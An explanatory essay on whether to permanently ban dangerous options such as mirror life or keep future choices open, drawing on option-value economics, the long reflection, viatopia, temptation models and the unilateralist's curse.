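# Ruling Out Dangerous Options for Good or Keeping Every Path Open

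## What does it mean to close an option, and for whom?

People who study humanity's long-term future disagree about what to do with dangerous possibilities. Many advise the present generation to keep its options open, because later people will probably know more about the world and about what is worth wanting. Others reply that a few courses of action are so dangerous and so hard to reverse that people should rule them out now. The dispute falls mainly within ethics and decision theory, but it also draws on environmental economics and law.

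Mirror life is a strong candidate for exclusion. The molecules of living things have a handedness. Natural amino acids are almost all left-handed, and natural sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. None exists, and the World Health Organization briefing *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the capacity to make one at least a decade away. Immune systems, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, evolved to deal with natural molecules and might fail against mirror ones. The organism could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with no way to remove it. The benefit of making mirror bacteria is small. They could make mirror-image drugs, but chemical synthesis could probably supply enough of those. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts the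 case with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for large-scale excavation.

Settling space looks different. The first people to divide up the resources beyond Earth may fix that division for as long as civilisation lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, lists this among the decisions that could become effectively permanent. It proposes an explicit but temporary ban on settling or acquiring those resources, so that nobody allocates them prematurely. In both cases the advice for today is to hold off, but the cases differ in what should happen afterwards.

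### The vocabulary

An option is a course of action that someone could take now or later, whether or not anyone intends to. Making a mirror bacterium will be an option as soon as some laboratory can do it, even if every laboratory would refuse. Closing an option means making it unavailable or forbidden, through law, norms, physical destruction or loss of capability.

"Irreversible" is harder to define. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every act is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. In a narrower and more useful sense, an effect is irreversible if undoing it is impossible, or so costly that no one realistically will. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. People can pay to restore some lost forests, but they cannot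 bring back anyone whom air pollution has killed. Irreversibility alone does not justify alarm, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions.

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that lets people make a later decision with better information. In a 1974 example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which Sunstein retells, the authorities must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. To use invented numbers, suppose logging is worth 60, and the standing forest is worth either 100 or 10, with even odds. In ten years the authorities will know which. The forest is worth 55 on average, so if they had to decide today, they would log. If they wait, they keep the forest in the good case (100) and log it in the bad case (60), for an average of 80. The option value is the 20 they gain over logging today, and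 waiting is the better choice as long as the delay loses them less than that. Fisher later wrote that the argument applies when costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a totalitarian world regime that nobody ever escaped, even with billions of people still alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Toby Ord shortened the definition in 2020 to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both versions. The details are still open, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether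 the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes fixed for a very long time. It can fall well short of existential catastrophe. Forethought gives a hypothetical example in which advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse society, worth 5% less at every later time. If a surviving future without that government has value V, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95V. Refusing is therefore better, even though the world government would not be an existential catastrophe. The numbers are hypothetical, so they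 are not evidence about real governments, but the example shows that a measure against extinction can do permanent harm that outweighs the risk it removes.

### Degrees of closing

People can close an option more or less firmly.

| Degree | What it is | What reopening takes |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to use it | The option stays lawful and available, but those who could take it do not | A change of mind |
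| Moratorium | A suspension that its makers intend to review or end | An end date, or a decision at the review |
| Conditional prohibition | A ban that lasts until stated conditions hold | Evidence that the conditions hold |
| Permanent prohibition | A ban with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it | Ordinary repeal |
| Entrenched prohibition | A ban that is harder to repeal than an ordinary rule | A supermajority, or some other raised hurdle |
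| Destruction of the capability | Loss of the materials, equipment or knowledge | Rebuilding them, if anyone can |

Several of these are already in use or under discussion for mirror life. Some of the scientists who now oppose making mirror bacteria once worked toward it, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and have chosen to stop. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a conditional prohibition in the journal *Science*, urging that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. A statement from the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference on biotechnology takes much the same form. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. That comes close to the last row of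 the table, except that the capability would never exist.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes the UNESCO committee as having gone further than the Asilomar signatories. By the table it went less far, since a moratorium is meant to be temporary and the Asilomar wording is not. Both descriptions are fair, because the terms of a ban are separate from the force behind it. A worldwide suspension that governments enforce would restrain more people than an open-ended plea at a conference. The order of the rows is also less strict than it looks. A conditional prohibition can last indefinitely if its condition is hard to meet, and the most convincing evidence about mirror organisms might come only from an experiment with a living one. In that case, the condition would work much like a permanent ban.

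This is one instance of a wider ambiguity in the word "permanent", which can describe a rule or the rule's effect, and neither guarantees the other. The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a permanent rule in that it has no end date. But any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, so the effect lasts only as long as the parties want it to. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government announced only a three-month suspension of nuclear power, but it became part of a complete phase-out. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* discusses this case alongside moratoria that ended quickly, such as the voluntary one of 1974 on recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from different organisms). He also describes a lasting effect that didn't require a prohibition. Building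 a nuclear plant in the United States has remained legal, but regulation became so demanding that capacity stayed roughly flat from 1990 until he wrote in 2023.

A permanent rule may be easier to undo than a temporary one, so anyone arguing against "permanent bans" needs to specify whether they object to how long a ban is meant to last or to how hard it is to undo.

### Closing an option for whom

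A laboratory that gives up work on mirror cells closes the option only for itself. It needs nobody's agreement, and it can reverse the decision next year. That is enough for many private choices, but it achieves little for mirror life, because the danger is the same whoever makes the first organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that the American government commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and work with the other scientific powers, above all China, towards collective restraint. The commitment closes the option for one country, but only collective restraint could close it for everyone, and that requires agreement, monitoring and some way of dealing with those who refuse.

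Closing an option for all later people takes more than an ordinary law. Even if every state signed a treaty tomorrow, the states of the next century could still withdraw. To bind them, the present generation would have to entrench the rule, destroy the capability, or shape institutions and values so thoroughly that nobody later wished to change course. Binding later people also changes the moral position, because living people can argue about a ban, vote against it or bargain for an exception, and people who do not yet exist cannot. But the present generation does not respect later people simply by forbidding nothing. If it leaves a dangerous option open and someone takes it, later people inherit the result. Extinction would close every option they might have had, because they would never exist.

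### An asymmetry, and why people dispute it

Much of the debate depends on the fact that people can usually lift a ban but cannot undo extinction. A society that mistakenly forbids something safe loses the benefits until it corrects the error, but one that permits something fatal never gets the chance to correct it. This is the redwood argument with higher stakes. When only one of two alternatives is irreversible, it is worth giving something up to stay with the reversible one. Kalra and colleagues rely on this argument when they reject a policy of watching and responding. They expect few reliable early warnings of mirror life, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

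The first objection is that a ban also has irreversible effects, since some people will never get benefits that arrive late. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to precaution, warns that every option in a decision may carry irreversible losses. For example, cutting the use of fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear energy, which has irreversible risks of its own. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares developing artificial intelligence far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Waiting for a safer operation can also cause an irreversible loss, because the patient may die first.

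A second objection concerns the word "usually". Bans can outlast the reasons for them, as Barnett fears a pause in AI development would. Extinction also may not be the only event with lasting effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that several events likely within our lifetimes, including the creation of institutions that advanced AI enforces, would have extremely persistent effects. A prohibition that advanced AI enforces might be about as hard to undo as the harm it prevents.

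These objections weaken the asymmetry but do not remove it, because people could still lift a mistaken ban, while extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake. But under the definition given above, an effect is irreversible if no one will realistically undo it, even if someone could. How much the asymmetry matters in a given case therefore depends on how likely people are to notice that a ban was a mistake and manage to repeal it.

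### Where the question arose

Economists were weighing irreversible choices about forests and rivers half a century ago. The question grew to its present scale in the literature on existential risk, where permanence is part of the definition. Bostrom drew from that literature a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. That left open what humanity should do once it was reasonably safe. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what is valuable. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists suggested lengths from "centuries (or more)" to "thousands or millions of years". MacAskill has since made the idea part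 of a broader one, viatopia, a halfway stage at which society is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Critics of the long reflection, among them Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, objected that making humanity safe would already require irreversible decisions about space, world government and enhancing human minds, which the reflection was supposed to inform.

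Writers have given three broad answers. Some would keep as many paths open as they can and trust future people to choose among them. Others would exclude a short list of options for good, because they doubt that any later discovery could make the risk worth taking. A third group would prohibit now and review later, though its members have opposite reasons. Forethought proposes a temporary ban on settling space to keep a choice open. The scientists who wrote about mirror life want nobody ever to make the organism unless new evidence justifies it.

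## Why keep every path open?

The case for keeping options open combines an economic result with a later claim about moral history. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the reasoning behind the redwood example. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in a separate paper the same year.

### A valley in two periods

Suppose an authority can build in an unspoilt valley now, build there next period, or leave it alone, and that nobody can undo the building. Building now gains 2. Next period the building proves to be worth either +10 or −10, with equal chance. The numbers are illustrative, but Fisher (1997) used the same structure in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* to restate the original result.

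| Policy | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 | 2 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | 0 | 0, whether it builds or not | 0 |

An authority that waits and learns builds only in the good case. It gives up a sure gain of 2 to avoid an even chance of losing 10, so it is better off by 3 on average. Waiting without learning is the worst policy, because the authority loses the early gain and then faces the same gamble.

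Fisher defines option value as the gap between the two kinds of waiting, which here is 5. If B is the later value of having built and N the later value of not having built, the option value is E[max(B, N)] − max(E[B], E[N]), where E is the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the value the authority expects if it sees the outcome before choosing, and the second is the value it expects if it must choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because an authority that sees the outcome can still make the choice it would have made without seeing it. Analysts who replace the uncertain benefit with an average leave this value out, and Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have done so.

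None of this depends on a dislike of risk, because the authority treats a loss of 10 as exactly as bad as a gain of 10 is good. Arrow and Fisher called their quantity "quasi-option value", a name the OECD still uses, to distinguish it from an older concept that does depend on risk aversion and can be negative. Fisher also proved that it is equivalent to a result about business investment by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm that can build a factory later holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. Postponing has value only because the firm learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

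Changing the numbers shows how much each condition matters. If the authority could demolish the building at no cost, building now would be worth 7, and waiting would be a mistake. The two policies are equally good at a demolition cost of 4, and waiting is better only if the cost is higher. If the authority gets a forecast instead of learning the truth, waiting is better than building now only when the forecast is right more than 70% of the time. If the later authority might ignore what was learned and build regardless, waiting is better only when the chance that it listens is above 40%.

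The authority should still build at once if building now would bring in more than 5 in the first period, because a gain that large outweighs the value of waiting. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article on strategy for the effective altruism movement, makes the same point about large gains. It adds that reversibility is worthless to people who are already certain or have no way of learning more. The model is also crude because it allows only full building or none. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when partial development is possible.

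### The argument from moral error

The authority in the valley knows what it wants and lacks only facts. Defenders of open options apply the same reasoning to people who may be wrong about what is worth wanting. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, but still thought slavery was justified because some people could not live a good life without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold convictions their descendants will find abominable, so he thinks they should put a lot of weight on what he calls moral option value, which means doing more moral research and keeping the future open enough to use the results.

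The philosopher Evan Williams gives a much fuller version in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He reserves "catastrophe" for serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility, such as American slavery. He has two reasons for thinking that his own society is probably committing one without knowing it.

One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Almost every society he can think of oppressed people on irrelevant grounds, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many participants thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right. Williams expects the first such generation to have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people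 took racial segregation for granted.

The other reason is that small doubts add up. Someone might be 95% confident of each of 15 propositions of the form "this practice is not a moral catastrophe", about prisons, farm animals, global poverty and so on. If the propositions are independent, that person should be only 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, confident that all of them are true. The figure depends heavily on independence, and moral beliefs that come from the same upbringing and ways of reasoning are probably correlated to some extent. If they were perfectly correlated, confidence in the whole set would stay at 95%. Williams still thinks 46% is too high, because the real list is much longer than 15. Correlation is also limited reassurance, because it makes a society that is badly wrong about one thing more likely to be wrong about several, and it doesn't weaken the historical argument.

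When people cannot identify the error they are making, insuring against each candidate separately doesn't work well. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars or rescuing too few people from tyrants, and no policy is safe against both mistakes. Insurance also costs money, and money spent on conservation cannot go to famine relief. Williams instead recommends speeding up the research and debate that would reveal the error, and building a society flexible enough to act on the discovery. Such a society would have savings to pay for the transition, towns that could function without private cars, laws that lapse unless renewed, and constitutions that people can amend. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to prevent the secession of the slave states. If enough states had ratified it, the amendment would have denied the federal government the power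 to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject.

Williams rejects the idea of doing as little as possible. A society that minimised its effect on the world might commit fewer wrongs, but it would neglect its duties to help, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents. His flexible society is busy and expensive, and he concedes that some measures he would take for progress may need reversing later.

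### The long reflection

Bostrom brought this reasoning into the study of existential risk. He argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve and, if possible, improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. *What is existential security?* describes how Ord developed the idea in his book *The Precipice*, where he argued that humanity should first reach existential security, then hold the long reflection, and then work to achieve its potential. Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low. For it to stay low, the yearly risk has to keep falling, because even a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 63% over 10,000 years.

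Ord uses option value to answer people who doubt that humanity's survival is good. Some philosophers hold that creating a happy person is not in itself good but creating a miserable one is bad, and a few conclude that a peaceful extinction would be better than a long future. According to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord replies that even someone fairly confident of this view cannot be certain of it. Humanity can still choose to end peacefully if it survives and later becomes confident enough, but dying out now would lose a wonderful future if the view is false.

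MacAskill's interviews describe the reflection most vividly. With extinction risk close to zero, perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is of value before anyone began settling the stars. He thinks little would be lost by waiting, since 10,000 years is at most 0.002% of the half a billion to a billion years the Earth perhaps has left, and stars will burn for far longer. Participants would leave as much as possible open at the start, including the method of moral inquiry. MacAskill calls it reckless to build a very capable AI and simply tell it to find out what is right and do it. He would have AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least for a very long time. If people never agreed, they could compromise by giving different parts of the universe to different ideals.

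Ord wrote in a 2026 comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as creating superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. Hanson criticised the idea as a freeze on change, but Ord said that neither he nor MacAskill had ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ended. Ord does not want a formal institution either. He sees the reflection as continuing the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years, and he fears that attempts to formalise it could get it stuck.

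### Viatopia

MacAskill explains this broader idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) by comparing humanity to hikers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know to climb to higher ground and look around. He argues against the utopian approach of choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, because past ideals look dreadful to later generations. Solving the most urgent problems one at a time avoids that mistake, but he thinks people who take this approach will have no way to set priorities when advanced AI brings many huge problems at once.

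His provisional list of what a society needs has ten items. Five would be useful whatever its members were aiming at, and he models them on the "primary goods" of the philosopher John Rawls, things that rational people want whatever else they want:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- enough coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
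- a very low risk of catastrophe

The other five concern steering:

- a wide variety of futures that remain possible
- people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- collective debate in which better arguments win over time
- decision procedures that help people achieve what they value as fully as possible
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

Keeping options open is therefore one of ten requirements, and it conflicts with the last one. If the arrangements are hard to overturn, later people who come to dislike them will have trouble changing them. MacAskill accepts closing some options to meet the other requirements.

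The two proposals may also differ in timing. Ord says he pictured the long reflection happening before superintelligence and believes MacAskill did too, whereas MacAskill presents viatopia as an answer to what should come after superintelligence. This difference remains uncertain in the interviews because MacAskill describes people reflecting with vastly greater intelligence than they have now and with AI already running the economy.

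### Open options compete

Nobody can keep every option open, since even the authority that waits permanently loses its chance of the first-period gain. A sensible planner will therefore ask which position makes the most others easy to reach. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* measures reversibility by how hard it is to go back. Anyone can dye a white cloth black, but making it white again takes far more work, so the owner of a white cloth in effect has both colours available. Similarly, a small political movement can usually grow, but a large one cannot easily shrink without damage.

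That test gives no answer when every position is hard to leave. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2021) gives the example of nuclear war, the best understood of Ord's risks, which humanity might be able to eliminate only by creating a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection concludes more broadly that reducing existential risk and retaining moral option value trade off against each other throughout, so humanity cannot finish one before it starts the other. Ord admits that his sequence is a simplification, but he still thinks the order is roughly right because people should deal with urgent dangers before they stop to reflect.

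The competition gets worse over time. According to the 2017 article, a movement that keeps getting chances to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually, unless the probability of doing so can fall below any minimum above zero. The same goes for a civilisation. If each year brought a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody began an irreversible settlement of space, the chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection before anyone did so would be about one in 22,000. Somebody therefore has to stop individuals from making that choice alone if it is to stay open for everyone.

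### When later people cannot use the option

Ord's reply about peaceful extinction depends on people in a bad future being able and willing to end it. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that they mostly would not be. The people who worry most about this speak of s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. According to the essay, a civilisation that produced such suffering would probably lack the compassion to want to stop or the coordination to manage it, since a civilisation with both would probably not have let things go so badly.

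Using the valley's numbers, suppose the long-term future is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and an early peaceful end is worth 0. If people would stop in every bad future, survival is worth 5 on average. If they would stop in only a tenth of the bad futures, it is worth 0.5. Bad news about the valley's building had no bearing on the authority's competence, but in the history of a civilisation, bad futures and the failure to stop go together, because the cruel or indifferent rulers who make a future terrible are also the people who would have to give it up.

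Several writers had already reached this conclusion for different reasons. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the essay quotes, think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people can now. Lukas Gloor objects that surviving first and leaving ethics until later protects against suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful altruists are already in charge. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlement begins before enough reflection, the distances between settlements could leave their inhabitants unable to coordinate on anything. The Notre Dame review similarly argues against Ord that survival could lock humanity into a state so bad that early extinction would have been an escape, and that this escape would no longer be available.

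Gloor himself concedes several points in reply. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a successful reflection, and somebody would need to be there to reduce it. Descendants may also discover considerations that change which risks matter. And if many people conclude after reflection that a large future is worth having, that may be a sign that the future is better than it looked. He thinks these points raise the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly. A commenter on the essay replied that its title claims too much. The objection applies to preventing extinction as a way of preserving choice, not to other ways of preserving it. Gloor doesn't recommend extinction either. He calls for more effort to make the future good if humanity survives.

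The objection seems right about bare survival. The remaining option value depends on what share of bad futures would still contain people able to notice the problem and change course, and these writers are guessing at that share. The objection is weaker against viatopia, because half of MacAskill's list concerns the quality of the people and institutions that will decide. But it does mean that some ethical questions can't be postponed. The Notre Dame reviewer argues that people need to know now whether a permanent dystopia is worse than extinction, since the answer affects which risks they should reduce first.

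### Would people reflect well?

Dai, a computer scientist who has written about these questions for many years, doubts that time to think would be enough, even if the future stays in decent hands. He lists eight human flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI. In his view, no moral theory works well, and people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising how bad. Morality in practice is largely a contest for status that discourages careful thought. Flattery and plausible arguments lead people astray, and they don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it. Dai would therefore replace the long reflection with a "Long Self-Correction", a slow repair of these faults that may not succeed, during which nobody gets the power to derail it for good.

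Ord answered that he agreed with so much of this that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the order of events. Dai doubts that humanity can make itself safe before it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people could reach a wrong conclusion early on or stop too soon out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to see and avoid them.

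Both base their hopes on the moral progress of the past few thousand years, which Dai calls mysterious. One commenter on his essay suggested that people may have changed less than their circumstances, because decent behaviour in public is now better rewarded and machines have made slavery less useful. As evidence, the commenter noted that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. Another worried that the result of reflection depends on the path it takes, since what people read first affects how they interpret everything after it. If either is right, a society could reflect for thousands of years without becoming wiser.

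This pessimism can also undermine the case for waiting. In the valley, waiting without learning was worth 0 and building at once was worth 2. If people could never learn what is valuable, preserving their choice would be pointless, although people who judge that poorly would also have little reason to trust the estimate of 2. Dai's position makes sense if humans judge badly now but slowly get better. The abolition of slavery is some evidence that they do, even if cheaper machines helped bring it about.

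### What the defenders claim

None of these writers wants every path kept open. Ord would hold back superintelligence and the settlement of the galaxy, MacAskill wants institutions that are hard to overturn, and Williams would spend on the scale of a war to make his society learn faster. Read charitably, "every path" means the futures that people might have good reason to choose once they know more, and the people, knowledge and institutions they would need to choose well. The claim is a presumption against large irreversible steps. It is strong only where the stakes are uncertain and somebody is likely to learn more and act on it, and a sufficiently large and well-understood gain can outweigh it. Someone who holds this view can consistently support a ban on anything that threatens people's ability to choose, but has reason to object if later, better-informed people could not lift the ban.

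## Why rule a path out in advance?

The authority in the valley could never do worse by keeping its choice, because it was always free to leave the valley alone. Kreps (1979) studied the same idea in a general form in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. A person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it, and Kreps assumed that removing items never makes a menu better. A hotel guest who is offered fish and beef can still have whatever she would have had if offered only fish. If she doesn't yet know which she will want, the longer menu may be better than either dish alone. If she already knows she will want fish, adding beef makes the menu no better or worse for her.

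People sometimes gain by giving up an option, as when smokers throw away their cigarettes or states sign treaties forbidding weapons they could build. The view that nobody ever gains this way assumes a single chooser whose aims stay the same, who makes no mistakes, and who pays nothing to keep options she isn't using. Humanity consists of billions of people who change their minds, make mistakes, and have to pay to guard the dangerous options they keep.

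### Temptation and changes of mind

The economics paper *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) starts with a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian meal than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at noon. She may therefore prefer a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both, even if she expects to resist, because resisting takes effort.

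They give the value of a menu A as

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the items on the menu. The function u measures how good an item is when she can commit to it in advance, and v measures how tempting it is at noon. To use invented numbers, let the vegetarian meal have u = 10 and v = 0, and let the hamburger have u = 4 and v = 3. Faced with both, she picks the vegetarian meal, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3. Resisting costs her 3, so the mixed menu is worth 7. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 and a hamburger bar is worth 4. If the craving is stronger, with v = 8, she gives in, and the mixed menu is worth only 4, the same as the hamburger bar.

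Set betweenness allows this. It is the assumption that combining two menus gives one that is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. Formally, if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B, where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and A ∪ B is the menu with every item from both. Kreps's premise would make the combined menu at least as good as either, so the two assumptions conflict whenever an extra item tempts the chooser.

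Set betweenness has exceptions, as Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge. If successive temptations wear a person down, two menus combined could be worse than either alone. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object that the assumption rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Their earlier paper, *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), is more useful here because it extends Kreps's work so that one person can want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. A sensible person can keep some items on the menu because she is unsure of her future tastes, while removing others because they would tempt her.

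The political counterpart is a government that renounces a weapon in peacetime. It may expect its own leaders to want the weapon badly in a war, or to spend much of the war resisting generals who do. The comparison works when the same people, with the same settled aims, are in charge before and during the war, but it works less well across generations. In an older theory, which the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955, a person's preferences change between morning and noon, and the morning self tries to keep the later one from acting on its new preferences. Removing the hamburger then helps one self and harms the other, so it is not clearly an improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory the preferences never change, and the woman is plainly better off without the temptation.

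A ban that binds people in the next century looks more like Strotz's case. Those people will have considered views of their own, and some of what their ancestors would see as giving in to temptation may be moral progress. Temptation is therefore a good reason for people to bind themselves, but a weaker reason to bind their descendants.

### When anyone can act alone

Kreps's premise is even weaker when there are many choosers. Suppose ten laboratories could each release an organism that would do more harm than good. All ten want only what is best for everyone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that releasing it would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With N actors and an error rate of p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

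When any member of a group can launch a project alone, the decision falls to whoever values the project most highly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. A large group's average estimate of a project's value tends to be close to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to be too high, and the error grows with the size of the group. In one of their examples, the project's true value is −1 and each actor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With four actors, the chance that at least one mistakenly launches the project is about even. Their historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a couple of dozen European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but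 had not. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. One way to comply is to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. Another is to give the decision to the group. Almost any group rule would help, even letting the tallest member choose, but a majority vote is better because it also cancels out individual errors. If the ten laboratories voted and needed six votes to proceed, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 40% to about three in a million. Both figures assume that the laboratories make errors independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, the chance would be 5% with or without a vote.

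So the curse is mainly a reason to take a decision away from individuals. It becomes a reason to close the option for the whole group only if those who lose the vote can go ahead anyway, or if the group can't tell who can act. That is a realistic worry about anything a small team can do in private.

The same arithmetic applies to the opposite error. If ten states must all agree before a ban can end, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block a good repeal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg illustrate the general point with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

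The best objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who tried to get his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a further principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that following their principle throughout history might have done net harm, because scholars used to be far too deferential, though they suspected that people remember the successful rebels better than the failures.

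If Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily. His example is a good argument against habitual deference, but it has little bearing on acts that would do permanent, worldwide harm if they failed. The essay allows for special caution about weapons technology, but adds that well-meaning individuals are a small part of that problem.

### Small risks that recur

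Even with one careful guardian in charge, keeping a dangerous option open long enough is unsafe because small yearly risks add up, as they do in Ord's account of existential security. If each year brings a 0.1% chance that someone misuses a dangerous technology with irreversible results, the chance of disaster over 1,000 years is about 63%.

The total risk of disaster can stay limited if the annual risk keeps falling, which is what Ord relies on. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total chance of disaster never exceeds about 18%, however long people wait. Anyone who argues from accumulating risk therefore has to explain why the annual risk would not keep falling as people gain experience. For some technologies it probably rises instead, because equipment gets cheaper and more people learn to use it.

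There is another gap in the argument. If a disastrous use becomes likelier the longer an option stays open, so does a good one.

### A model of an open option

A simple model can compare keeping an option open with closing it. Suppose that each year there is a chance g that someone uses the option well, which brings a benefit B, and a chance h that someone uses it disastrously, which brings a loss L. Guarding the option subtracts c each year. The model ends after the first use of either kind. Closing the option has a net value of 0.

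Let V be the value of having the option open. In the first year it yields gB − hL − c on average. With chance 1 − g − h nobody uses it, and people start the next year in the same position, with an option still worth V. So

V = gB − hL − c + (1 − g − h)V,

and solving for V gives

V = (gB − hL − c)/(g + h).

The denominator is always positive, so people should keep the option open only if gB > hL + c.

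Suppose g = 1%, h = 0.1%, B = 1 and c = 0. Good use is then ten times as likely as disaster in any given year, so ten out of eleven endings are good. If the loss from disaster is five times the benefit of good use, V is about 0.45 and people should keep the option. If the loss is twenty times the benefit, V is about −0.91 and they should close it. They break even when the loss is ten times the benefit. When guarding is free, the rule is to keep the option if g/h is greater than L/B.

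| Case | g | h | L | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate loss | 1% | 0.1% | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Large loss | 1% | 0.1% | 20 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Large loss, ten times slower | 0.1% | 0.01% | 20 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Large loss, disaster five times rarer | 1% | 0.02% | 20 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Moderate loss, with guards | 1% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
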